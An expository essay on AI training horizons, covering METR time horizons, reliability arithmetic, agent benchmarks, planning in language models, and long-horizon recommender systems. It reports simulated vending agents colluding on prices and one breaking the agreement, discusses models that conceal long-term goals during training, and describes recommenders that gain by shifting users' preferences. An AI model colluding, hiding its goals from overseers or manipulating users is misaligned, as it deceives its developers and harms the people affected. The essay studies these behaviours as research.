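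In the runs behind the curve, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been a coin toss, six runs of a task would all have had the same result only about 3% of the time. GPT-5's failures at this length therefore depended mostly on which task it had, and only partly on random slips. An agent that always fails the same task lacks something that more attempts or more careful checking won't supply. That could be foresight, but it could equally be knowledge of a particular tool.

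### What the trend cannot separate

METR's figures don't show whether a model was trained on short or long episodes, and developers seldom disclose the length of their training episodes. They also withhold other details of their research. Before METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

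The essay *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and have grown about tenfold a year since, and it links the faster pace to the growth of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning includes one-turn problems with checkable answers as well as long agent runs, so it could have lengthened METR's horizons by making each step more reliable, without any long training horizon.

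METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the gains mainly to greater reliability and adaptability to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Marcus thinks much of the recent progress came from the software around the models, such as code interpreters and automatic verification. Neither explanation requires a model to plan further ahead.

A developer could test whether a model benefits from long-horizon training by training two copies of it on the same tasks with the same amount of compute. One copy would learn from scores on short segments, and the other from the final results of whole episodes. If the second copy's advantage grew with the length of the test tasks, the difference in training horizon would be the cause. If both did equally well at every length, the developer could avoid the expense of training on whole episodes.

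METR's suite also contains few of the tasks in which foresight matters most. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin quotes METR's list of differences between its tasks and real work. Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource, very few punish a single mistake, and none involve other agents. Shared budgets and irreversible actions are two of the main reasons a myopic policy loses, so a model could do very well on this suite and still choose badly where they arise.

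Doublings of the time horizon also don't all represent the same amount of progress, because the time a task takes humans is only a loose guide to how hard it is for AI systems. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems, while difficulty climbs steadily at longer lengths. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

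### Horizons on real work

Agents have much shorter horizons on the work that companies actually give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its coding agents complete real research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is adjusted for ambiguous requests and faulty tools.

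Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and someone who knows it well may need far less time for the same work. Naam cites estimates that this could account for a factor of up to ten, but the gap he finds is more than thirtyfold. The rest probably reflects how messy real tasks are. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their scores dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

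Success rates at OpenAI also varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Monitoring can take many hours but often requires few decisions, so its task horizon may be short. A developer should count the dependent decisions in a task before concluding from its duration that it needs long-horizon training.

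Tasks that call for judgement remain difficult for models at any length. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations for its November update, and that its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Scoring an argument takes one step, so a longer training horizon would not obviously help. But an evaluation's value appears only when researchers use it, so rewarding models for designing useful ones is slow and expensive.

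### Small gains in accuracy, much longer runs

When every mistake is fatal, the arithmetic of per-step survival also gives the longest run that a system completes half the time. With an accuracy of $p$ per step, that length is

$$T_{50} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p} \approx \frac{0.69}{1-p}.$$

A system with 99% per-step accuracy completes 69 steps about half the time, and one with 99.9% completes 693. The two would score almost the same on a test of single steps, so a developer who compares models only on short tests can conclude that progress has nearly stopped even though the length of the runs they can complete has grown tenfold.

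*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses a synthetic task to study this kind of long execution, in both standard models and models that write out their reasoning before answering. The experimenter can make every step of a synthetic task equally simple and add as many steps as needed. If success falls as the task gets longer, the experimenter can rule out harder steps as the cause.

The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant, which may not hold for a real agent. As the agent works, its context grows and comes to include its own mistakes, which it may imitate or build on. A developer can test this by giving the agent the same next step after two histories of equal length, one clean and one with a few planted errors. If accuracy drops only after the history with errors, removing mistakes from the record should help. If it drops after both, context length is the more likely problem.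 Both are failures of reliability that could occur even if the agent had planned perfectly.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) tests reliability on an extremely long task, the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. A tower of $n$ discs needs $2^n - 1$ moves, so 20 discs need 1,048,575.

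The paper's system completed more than a million steps with no errors, using three measures:

1. It splits the puzzle into the smallest possible subtasks.
2. Several model calls vote on the answer to each subtask.
3. It discards answers that show signs of trouble, which makes it less likely that several calls make the same mistake.

A simple calculation shows how much voting can achieve. Suppose each call errs 1% of the time, all wrong answers agree with each other, and voting continues until one answer leads by $k$ votes. The wrong answer then wins with a probability of

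$$\frac{0.01^k}{0.99^k + 0.01^k}.$$

With a lead of three, the chance of a wrong move is about one in a million, and a 20-disc run succeeds about a third of the time. With a lead of four, the chance falls to about one in a hundred million, the run succeeds 99% of the time, and each move takes only about four calls on average.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent. If the model most often picks the wrong move in one position out of 10,000, voting will select the wrong move in those positions, and a 20-disc run would contain about a hundred of them. The third measure matters for this reason, and a developer should check how often repeated calls make the same error before relying on a vote.

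The only difficulty in this task was reliability, because the puzzle has a known solution that requires no look-ahead. On every other move, the player shifts the smallest disc to the next peg in a fixed direction. On the moves in between, the player makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disc in place. The people who discovered this rule did the planning, so anyone who knows it can play perfectly by looking at the current position and remembering whether the smallest disc moved last.

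The paper finds that the approach scales well when the task is split into tiny subtasks and becomes infeasible otherwise. Payroll runs and data migrations might suit it, since somebody can write down the correct procedure in advance. METR's typical debugging task doesn't suit it, because nobody knows the list of subtasks until the first few fixes reveal it. Splitting such a task requires foresight, and a vote on each small step can't reveal that the system is solving the wrong subtasks.

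### Running a business for a simulated year

Simulated businesses fall between the puzzle and real work. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes an Andon Labs benchmark in which an agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. The agent manages stock, prices, orders and daily fees, negotiates with suppliers who may try to exploit it, and uses many millions of tokens. The score is the average of five runs.

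In a competitive version, several models run rival machines and can email each other. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished the year with the highest average balance, $11,182, against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Rivals affect each other's sales, so this figure can't be compared with scores from the solo version.

Epoch AI describes the benchmark as a test of long-horizon reliability, though the business itself may need only modest foresight. A shop that can sell leftover stock tomorrow can often order well one period at a time, as long as it values that stock correctly. The agent must do this for hundreds of simulated days in a row without losing track of an order or accepting a bad price. Experience with a real shop also suggests that reliability matters. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) describes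 an experiment with Anthropic in which a language model ran a small shop. The shop lost money in the first phase because mistakes and exploitable discounts compounded. It did better in the second phase, but a newer model, new instructions, more tools and new roles were all introduced together, so it is unclear which of them helped.

The competing agents' behaviour looks more strategic. They began to coordinate prices once they learned that they would share a street, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price, then soon sold below it. Keeping such an agreement means losing sales now but preserves higher prices later, so it could be a sign of planning ahead. It could also be imitation, since the training data of these models includes a lot of text about price-fixing. An experimenter could distinguish the two by varying how much of the year remains. An agent that weighs later profits should keep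 the agreement more often with ten months left than with ten days left, whereas an agent that is imitating has less reason to change.

### Do next-token predictors prepare for later tokens?

Pre-training scores a language model on one token at a time, but the model can still learn to compute and store information that helps it predict later tokens. In a transformer, the usual architecture of language models, the computation at each position can use results from earlier positions. When training corrects a prediction at position 40, it therefore also adjusts the computation at position 10 that contributed to that prediction.

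*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) distinguishes two explanations for why a model's internal state can often be used to predict words several positions ahead. In pre-caching, the model computes something that is of little use for the next token because it will help with later ones. For example, while processing a sentence about the weather in a crime story, it might record where a key is hidden. In the breadcrumbs explanation, the features that best predict the next token happen to be useful for later ones too. Recognising that the text is a crime story, for instance, helps the model predict both the next word and a word twenty positions later.

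To measure the difference, the researchers trained models myopically, so that the computation at each position learned only from its own next token. If an ordinary model predicts better than a myopic one, it gains something from preparing for later tokens. They found little sign of pre-caching in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, but it became more important with scale and was no longer negligible in larger models.

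*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) examined Gemma 2, an open model from Google. The researchers scored each of the model's internal features by how much it owed to pre-caching, then trained simple linear predictors to read tokens up to five positions ahead from the model's internal state. At every distance, the features with high pre-caching scores contributed less to these predictions than the others did. The researchers took this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs. The result does show that predicting a later token from a model's internal state is poor evidence of planning, but five tokens of ordinary text leave little room for a plan.

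How far ahead a model prepares seems to depend on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compressed the computation a model does before its next output into a short code, and measured how much this code reveals about the tokens that follow. For strings generated from a formal grammar, the code was informative mainly about the next few tokens. For path-finding problems, where a wrong first step can make the goal unreachable, it was also informative about much later tokens. This held for models trained to predict only the next token as well as for those trained to predict several, so a one-token training horizon was enough to produce longer preparation when the task required it.

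A model could encode information about later tokens without using it. Anthropic's 2025 research on planned rhymes tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku uses such information. When the model wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, features for candidate rhyme words were active before it wrote the line's first word. Suppressing the leading candidate made the model end the line with another rhyme, and inserting an unrelated word made it write a line that led up to that word. The planned ending therefore helped determine the words before it. Claude 3.5 Haiku had also been trained further after pretraining, so the result doesn't show that next-token prediction alone produced the planning.

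A line of verse covers perhaps ten tokens within one reply, while an agent may need to look ahead over dozens of turns. Agents can do much of this in written reasoning, where developers can read it, but the amount they can do without writing anything down is growing. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested the model on problems it had to solve without written reasoning. The model solved half of the problems at a difficulty that takes humans probably 15 to 40 minutes, though this estimate is rough because the model came close to the test's ceiling. Solving a hard problem silently isn't the same as planning, but developers can no longer assume that a model has no plan just because its written reasoning doesn't mention one.

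### Measuring look-ahead in an agent

A developer can measure look-ahead by changing a fact that matters only late in a task and observing whether the system's early behaviour changes. Suppose a coding assistant reads at the start of a session that the release system, which it will reach around step 60, rejects any file with more than 300 lines. In a second session, the limit is 3,000 lines and everything else is the same. If the assistant splits its files at step 5 in the first session but not in the second, it took the later step into account when it made the early choice.

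The developer then moves the release check to step 10, step 30 or step 100 and records where the difference between the sessions disappears. The rule should be invented, because an assistant may split files out of habit if short files are common in its training data. Sessions that say the limit applies to a different project also help. If the assistant splits its files there too, it is reacting to the mention of a limit without considering its consequences.

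This test measures how far ahead a system looks when the relevant fact is in front of it. Finding out which distant facts matter is harder, and a system that passes this test may still fail at it. The developer can check for this by putting the limit in a configuration file that the assistant would open only if it thought ahead to the release.

### How goals might outlast the episode

The argument for expecting goals to stay within the episode is that training can't respond to anything that happens after the episode ends, so it never directly rewards a system for caring about what happens later. If a system gives up reward within the episode for the sake of something later, training penalises it.

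Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* applies this argument equally to episodes of five minutes and of a month. Even a year-long episode puts no direct pressure on a model to care about the distant future. Carlsmith still expects longer episodes to make such goals somewhat more likely. A model trained on month-long episodes gets used to reasoning about long-term consequences and learns to predict them better, and it could use both to pursue a long-term goal. He also has what he calls a very hazy intuition that a model trained to care about a month will more readily extend its concern indefinitely, but says he can't justify it.

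Training on short episodes can also produce long-term goals. If a company wants a model to maximise next year's profit, it can't wait a year for every reward, so it may reward behaviour that seems likely to raise profit. The model might then learn to care about next year's profit, or only about the company's assessment. Carlsmith points out that such assessments are less precise than real outcomes. An evaluator may be able to tell that a strategy will probably make money in three years, but not whether it will also harm outsiders. Several long-term goals would then earn the same reward, and the company couldn't control which one the model learned. So even if a judge who looks ahead removes the incentive for multi-step hacks, the model may still learn a long-term goal the company didn't intend.

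Researchers have proposed other routes as well:

- Pre-training teaches models to imitate people, including people with long-term plans. A model that takes on such a character during a short task might bring the character's goals with it.
- A goal without a time limit may be simpler to represent than one with a limit. "Sell as much as possible" needs no end date, while "sell as much as possible before midnight" does.
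- Selection between training runs can reward what a single run does not. Suppose a developer trains a hundred shop agents on daily profit and, every 50 days, replaces the worse half with copies of the better half. Agents that invest for later weeks will then tend to survive, although no daily reward favours them.
- A model with a wrong goal may do better in training if it also cares about the future. It then has a reason to behave as the developer wants for now, so that training doesn't change its goal. Training could favour the longer goal because it improves behaviour within the episode.

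Of these routes, selection between runs has experimental support. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger and colleagues added an outer loop of this kind to systems with short-term rewards, and it sometimes produced behaviour that sacrificed reward now for more later. In one test, each step was like a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and its later self, in which cooperating lowered the immediate reward and raised the reward at the next step. A simple value-learning agent sometimes cooperated even without the outer loop. The experiments show that training can produce far-sighted behaviour by accident in small systems, but not that a language model forms a goal it would pursue in new ways. The other routes are arguments about what training could produce, and whether it does is an empirical question.

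### A test for long-term goals

The basic test gives a model a choice between slightly more reward within the episode and a benefit that arrives after it ends. For example, a coding assistant could spend its last few steps either raising its score or documenting the code for whoever works on it next month. In matched runs, the developer tells the assistant that the project will be deleted tonight. An assistant that writes the documentation in both cases is acting out of habit, but one that writes it only when the project will continue is at least responding to later consequences.

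Even that could be a learned rule about when to write documentation. Stronger evidence would come from a new situation where the familiar action no longer helps but an unfamiliar one does. A model that aims at the project's future should switch to the unfamiliar action, while a model following a rule about documentation has no reason to.

Comparing versions of the model can then show where the goal came from.

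| Possible route | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|
| Longer episodes | Train copies that differ only in episode length |
| A judge's assessments | Let the judge's forecast and the likely real outcome point to different actions |
| Imitated characters | Run the test before any reinforcement learning |
| Simplicity | Train copies with and without an explicit time limit in the instructions |
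| Selection between runs | Train with the outer loop switched on and off |

Deception is the hardest route to test, because a model that hides its goals during training has a reason to hide them from the test too. A developer can at least measure how often the test misses such models. One team trains several models to have long-term goals and conceal them, and a second team applies the test without knowing which models these are. If the second team finds only half of them, a clean result for a new model is weak evidence that it has no hidden long-term goals.

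## What recommendation and advertising systems gained from longer horizons

Recommendation and advertising systems have the longest record of live tests on how far ahead a system should optimise. Companies can randomly assign millions of users to different versions and see who comes back weeks later. Some systems use reinforcement learning to learn from rewards that arrive hours or sessions later. Others learn from short-term feedback but add a proxy, an early measurement or prediction that indicates the long-term outcome.

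### Google: users who learn to ignore advertisements

Suppose a search page shows four ads and users click 5% of them, which gives 0.20 clicks per page. A fifth ad lowers the click rate to 4.6% but raises the total to 0.23 clicks, a gain of 15%. If the extra ads are poor, users gradually learn to ignore ads in general. Once the click rate has fallen to 3.8%, the page gets 0.19 clicks, 5% fewer than with four ads, though a two-week test might have shown only the initial gain.

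Running the same test for longer doesn't solve the problem, as Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain. The immediate effect of a fifth ad varies with the season and with other updates to the system, and even small variations can hide the slower change in users. Google's search ads team therefore used two designs that isolate what users have learned:

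- In a post-period, both groups see the same page again after months of different treatment. Any remaining difference in clicking comes from what the treated group learned.
- In a cookie-cookie-day comparison, a fresh random sample of users sees the five ads for one day only. On that day it sees the same page as the group that has had five ads for months. In the example, the fresh sample would click 4.6% of the ads and the long-treated group 3.8%. The team can repeat this daily and watch the change as it happens.

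Across ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, users' willingness to click approached a new level roughly exponentially. If it took 30 days to move halfway to that level, a two-week test would capture 28% of the shift and a three-month test 88%.

*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) found that the quality of the ads users had already seen or clicked drove these changes. Google could therefore build a model that predicted a new design's long-term effect from ad quality, which it can measure immediately. Each data point was a study of about three months, so the team had very few, and several studies tested similar changes. Splitting the data at random would exaggerate the model's accuracy, because near-copies of the training studies would end up in the validation set. The model also didn't cover changes to page layout, whose effects were much harder to predict.

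In 2011, Google changed its ad auction to give more weight to users' satisfaction after a click. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues, who worked on these ads, describe this cut as good for both users and the business. Neither change required long-horizon training. The auction still chose ads one page at a time, using a score that included the long-term effect, just as the score in the investment example included the 20 days of gains.

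### YouTube: was it the horizon?

YouTube has used reinforcement learning directly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes one of several systems that nominated candidate videos for a separate model to rank. The system counted rewards over the following 4 to 10 hours. One change raised watch time by 0.85%, but its purpose was to account for the page showing several videos at once. A system trained to find the single best video gives the second and third best too little chance of appearing. The 0.85% is therefore not evidence that counting later rewards helped, and YouTube didn't publish a test with different discount factors.

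A three-week YouTube test in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) is better evidence. The researchers kept the existing ranker's network design and inputs but trained it to predict engagement over later visits as well as the current one. For each clicked video, the training target was the immediate engagement plus the estimated value of the user's next visit. They discounted that value according to the time between visits, because people can return after an hour or a week.

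Users of the long-term version spent significantly more time per session than users of the production system, which optimised immediate engagement. Here the effect came from reinforcement learning across visits, and the horizon was the main difference between the versions. However, three weeks is too short to show whether the gain would have persisted through the kind of slow learning that Google found.

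### Spotify: predicting who will return

Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, describe a proxy for lasting podcast habits. Spotify's existing system recommended the show a user was most likely to try. The new one used the score

$$\text{chance of a first listen} \times (1 + \text{expected return days}),$$

where return days are the days in the following two months on which the user listens to the show again. A show with a 10% chance of a listen and two expected return days scores 0.3. Another with a 6% chance and nine expected return days scores 0.6, so Spotify recommends it even though fewer people will try it.

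The researchers fitted the return-day model on people who had discovered each show at least 60 days earlier, using a description of each person's tastes to predict how many days they came back. They included discoveries from anywhere in the app, which gave them far more data than a single recommendation slot would have.

In the first live test, each user received one recommendation in a banner, and Spotify followed their listening for 60 days. For 63% of users, the test versions did not all choose the same show. Among these users, the long-term score produced fewer first listens than the old system but 81% more minutes with the recommended show and 32% more days of listening to it. A second test changed a whole row of recommendations for nine weeks, and total podcast listening in week eight rose by 1.7%. This figure is much smaller than the 81% because it covers every podcast the user played,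 not only the recommended show. It is the better guide to what the company gained, and the increase took weeks to appear in full.

Maystre and colleagues interpret their method as one round of policy improvement in reinforcement learning, though in practice it relied on a short-term model and a proxy. They also tried a more direct approach, comparing the old and new banner policies by users' total podcast listening over 60 days, but could not tell the policies apart even with 2.56 million users. The standard error was more than 350 times that of their own estimate, so matching its precision would take more than 120,000 (350²) times as much data.

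### Kuaishou: rewarding the return visit

The Chinese short-video app Kuaishou trained a system called RLUR mainly to shorten the time until a user next opens the app (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023, *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*). Each time the app picks six videos, RLUR adjusts how much weight the app gives to eight predictions, such as watch time and likes.

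The return-time signal arrives only after the session ends. If RLUR discounted every request by 0.95, a request made 50 requests earlier would receive 8% of the signal's weight. RLUR therefore doesn't discount within a session and applies 0.95 only between sessions, which gives a horizon of roughly 20 sessions. It also divides the actual return time by a predicted one, because some people open the app more often regardless of what it recommends.

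In a live test of more than 100 days, RLUR raised the number of app openings by 0.45%, daily active users by 0.2% and next-day retention by 0.053%. If 600,000 of a million users would have returned the next day anyway, that increase in retention means about 320 more would return. The gains grew slowly for 80 days and then quickly until day 100, so a short test would have missed most of them. RLUR kept learning throughout the test, so the growth may not have come from changes in users' habits.

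The live test compared RLUR with a different kind of optimiser, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the longer horizon, but a simulation in the same paper does. Next-day retention in the simulation was 59.6% for a simple version that counted only the next return visit, 60.1% for one that also counted later visits, and 61.8% for the full method. Most of the improvement therefore came from the other techniques, which include using watch time and likes as additional rewards.

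### Tests published in 2025 and 2026

Newer live tests use both reinforcement learning and proxies for retention. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to the relationship between a Kuaishou viewer and a particular author. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) trains a Pinterest model to predict whether users will come back to items they save, as a proxy for retention.

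| Live test | What carried the long-term effect | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| Kuaishou live streams, July–October 2024 | Reinforcement learning | Revenue +38.64% |
| Kuaishou short videos, November–December 2024 | Reinforcement learning | Watch time +0.131%, weekly retention +0.021% |
| Pinterest, April–June 2025 | Proxy | Clicks on revisited items +0.95% to +1.42% |

The same Kuaishou method had a very large effect on live-stream revenue but a very small one on retention, so a large gain in one metric is weak evidence of a gain in another. Pinterest measured revisits, which its model had learned to predict, so the result confirms that the model works but not that revisits keep people on Pinterest.

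Other teams have started to train on what users say. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) uses questionnaire answers as a training signal and reports significant gains in watch time and satisfaction in a test on 5.1% of traffic. The answers are again a proxy, since they arrive long before anyone knows whether the user will stay.

A recommender trained with reinforcement learning doesn't always optimise over a long horizon. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) says that well-known deployments such as OneRec are trained to agree with an existing ranking model instead of optimising long-term reward. The researchers' own music recommender does optimise over a session, with a discount factor of 0.9 per track, but they evaluated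 it only on recorded data.

### How a proxy is validated and how it fails

A proxy has to respond quickly and still predict the outcome after the company allows for other explanations. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) looked for behaviour that preceded a rise from at most one active day a week to at least three. It compared each user with their own recent baseline, because heavy users do more of everything.

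Such a search still finds correlations. Someone who has just become interested in cooking may explore more recipes and return more often, even if the exploring doesn't cause the return. If the company hides the search button, exploration will rise while people get annoyed and leave. The paper therefore treats its results as a ranked list of candidates for live tests.

Spotify's proxy depends on a condition that statisticians call surrogacy. Among users who have listened to a show, how they found it must not affect whether they return. A misleading banner would break this condition by attracting people who try the show and never come back. Maystre and colleagues checked the condition by comparing predicted and actual return days for banner listeners, and the two matched almost perfectly. Their method also assumes that recommending one show doesn't reduce listening to others. Total listening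 rose in the second test, which suggests that any such loss was smaller than the gain.

Even a live test can miss a long-term benefit if the benefit reaches both the test group and the control group. A video platform that shows little-known videos to some users may discover good ones, which it then recommends to everyone. Su, Liu and colleagues (2023) report in *Long-Term Value of Exploration* that ordinary tests of such exploration often show neutral or negative results. They instead measured how exploration enlarged the pool of good content, and then how a larger pool affected users.

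A company should also track groups that the optimisation could harm. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) describes a four-week test on the job site Wantedly Visit that compared recommendations meant to keep job seekers active with recommendations meant to produce the most matches. The researchers also monitored whether companies left the site, since a policy could please job seekers at employers' expense.

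### Gaining by changing the user

A system that optimises over a longer period can raise its reward by choosing better items or by changing what people want. Suppose a user clicks 30% of the news videos shown and 20% of the angry political ones, but would click 50% of the political ones after seeing ten. Showing those ten loses one click on average compared with showing news. Each later political video gains 0.2 clicks, so five more recover the loss. A system that maximises only the next click keeps showing news, whereas one that maximises total clicks over more than 15 videos switches to politics, whether or not the user would welcome the change in their tastes.

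Short-horizon systems change people too, as ads blindness shows, but their training doesn't reward them for it. Spotify's score explicitly rewards forming habits. A habit of listening to a favourite podcast is probably welcome, but return days alone don't show whether a listener has a welcome habit or a compulsion. The Kuaishou revenue result has the same problem, because people could spend more on live streams out of either enjoyment or poor self-control.

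In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger and colleagues study a simulated recommender that earns reward for predicting clicks accurately. It can improve its predictions by learning what users like or by changing who uses it and what they click. The researchers tried to remove the incentive to cause such changes by rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that a learner wouldn't benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in simple test environments but not well in the recommender.

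Keeping the training horizon short does not fully protect against far-sighted behaviour either. If a company tests many short-horizon recommenders and launches the one with the best retention after 100 days, it adds the kind of outer loop that produced such behaviour in Krueger and colleagues' other experiments.

Measuring such changes in real people is difficult. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) uses automated accounts that first copy a real user's viewing history, which helps separate what the recommender contributes from what the user seeks out. In another experiment, the accounts switch from far-right to moderate videos to see how quickly the recommendations follow. Bots have no preferences, so this method can measure what YouTube offers but not whether it changes what viewers want. In *What News Recommendation Research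 Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025), the developers of a research platform for news knew of little or no published work on how people's experience of recommenders develops over time.

A company could use Google's post-period by showing both groups the same varied selection after months of different recommendations, then comparing what they choose. It could also ask users whether they are happy with how their habits have changed. To measure the combined effect of many product changes, it could keep a long-term holdout group that receives none of them. Collis's *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* describes such a group at Facebook.

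### What carries over to other systems

Longer horizons raised overall use at Spotify and Kuaishou by about 2% or less. Gains of that size are valuable to a company with hundreds of millions of users, but a company with ten thousand users could not detect them. Larger gains are plausible where an early decision directly limits later ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes a budget hotel chain that used reinforcement learning to set its average discount over the 90 days before each night's stay. A room sold cheaply in advance is no longer available to a guest who would pay more. Revenue per available room rose by 11.8% in a trial at five hotels. The ride-hailing company DiDi matched drivers to passengers partly by how valuable the driver's location would be after the trip. Drivers' income rose by 1.3% on average, though it fell in one of the smaller cities. Neither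 test separates the effect of the longer horizon from the effects of the rest of the new system.

Trying unfamiliar actions can also reduce performance. Meta collected training data for an automated bidding system by adding small random changes to advertisers' bids, and these changes alone lowered performance by about half a percent during the two weeks of collection.

Spotify's narrow measurements are probably the most useful precedent for a coding assistant. A team's total output over two months depends on far more than the assistant, but a developer can record how much of the assistant's code survives or needs repair. The developer can then train a model to predict this from the code on the day it is written, and use the prediction as a reward alongside the test results. A developer of companion chatbots would have to be more careful about rewarding return visits, because becoming lonelier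 may lead a user to return more often.

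## Will most deployed systems need it?

Spotify and Kuaishou could measure how much a longer horizon helped because they had millions of users to compare. Nobody can run that kind of test on AI systems in general, so the dispute over how many of them will need long-horizon training depends more on argument. Much of it goes back to an essay that computer scientists Barak and Edelman published in late 2022 and to other researchers' replies beneath it.

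### The case for short-term systems

Barak and Edelman respond to the fear that AI systems with long-term goals could take control away from people. They accept that AI will surpass people in many technical fields and, for the sake of argument, that somebody may build a system that plans years ahead. But they doubt that such systems will be the only powerful ones in important fields. If they were, a company or country that restricted itself to short-term AI would fall far behind. Otherwise, people who use short-term AI can keep up with a long-term system.

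A short-term goal, in their sense, produces work that others can judge on its merits. Designing a bridge is a short-term goal, because engineers can test the design before anyone builds it, even though the bridge has to stand for decades. Maximising a company's value over the next decade is a long-term goal, because nobody can assess the strategy with confidence until the company has followed it.

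Barak and Edelman's distinction between short-term and long-term goals differs from the distinction between short and long training horizons. They count winning a chess game as a short-term goal, yet AlphaZero learned chess from the final results of games with dozens of moves, which is long-horizon optimisation. A coding agent that learns from hidden tests after 200 tool calls would also have a short-term goal in their sense. So they could be right that few systems need ten-year goals, even if many systems benefit from training on results hundreds of steps away.

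Barak and Edelman's main thought experiment compares two ways for a company to use AI. In the first, an AI adviser recommends a decision, such as selling a product at a loss, and explains how it would improve a measure that managers understand, such as market share. The managers decide, then check whether market share rose. In the second, an AI chief executive follows a strategy that makes no measurable progress along the way, has no short explanation and pays off only if the company sticks with it. Barak and Edelman see little evidence that such strategies work outside games, and they doubt that a board would trust one blindly.

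They expect training to favour short-term systems too, partly because the learning signal may shrink exponentially as the horizon grows. They also don't expect a system to make up for this by learning after deployment. A worker who reads ten pages a day takes in about two million tokens a year, so a trillion tokens of training data equals about 500,000 years of that reading. (They say five million years, which is ten times too high by their own figures.) Most of the system's abilities would therefore come from its original training.

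They also suggest that people could extract useful short-term parts from a long-term planner, or have it explain its plans. Checking an idea is usually easier than finding it, which is why undergraduates can learn quantum mechanics. Paul Christiano, who had proposed approval-directed agents in 2014, replied that nobody knew how to extract such parts even in principle.

### Weather forecasts and test scores

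The claim that skill brings diminishing returns over long horizons starts from weather forecasting. Forecasts have become much more accurate as technology has improved, but they are still far less accurate further ahead. Heavy numerical simulation is most useful for forecasting days to weeks ahead, and beyond that it loses its advantage over simple rules. Barak and Edelman expect business and politics to behave similarly, because outcomes depend on many people who are hard to predict.

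A commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay refined its argument by suggesting that skill makes the most difference in medium-range forecasts. Two forecasters of unequal skill do about equally well on easy short-range questions, because both are nearly always right, and on very distant ones, because neither can know much. But the middle range can move outward as methods improve, so the argument doesn't set a permanent limit on useful foresight.

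Good planning also doesn't always need a good forecast. A farmer can't predict which weeks will be dry next summer but can build a reservoir that helps in any of them. So the weather evidence counts more against elaborate plans that depend on a particular sequence of events than against long-term planning in general.

The other evidence comes from Dal Bó and colleagues, who matched men's scores on the Swedish army's entrance tests with their later occupations. Scores are in standard deviations above the average.

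| Occupation | Average test score | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | +1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | +1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | +0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | +0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | +0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | +0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | +0.4 | 675 |

Chief executives of large companies earn three times as much as doctors but score lower on the army's test. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average. But the army's scale doesn't go high enough to test this. It runs from 1 to 9, with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, so the top score is only two standard deviations above average.

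A reply to Barak and Edelman cites another analysis of the Swedish data, which found that chief executives' scores also rise steadily with the logarithm of their company's assets and of their own pay, although the effect isn't very large.

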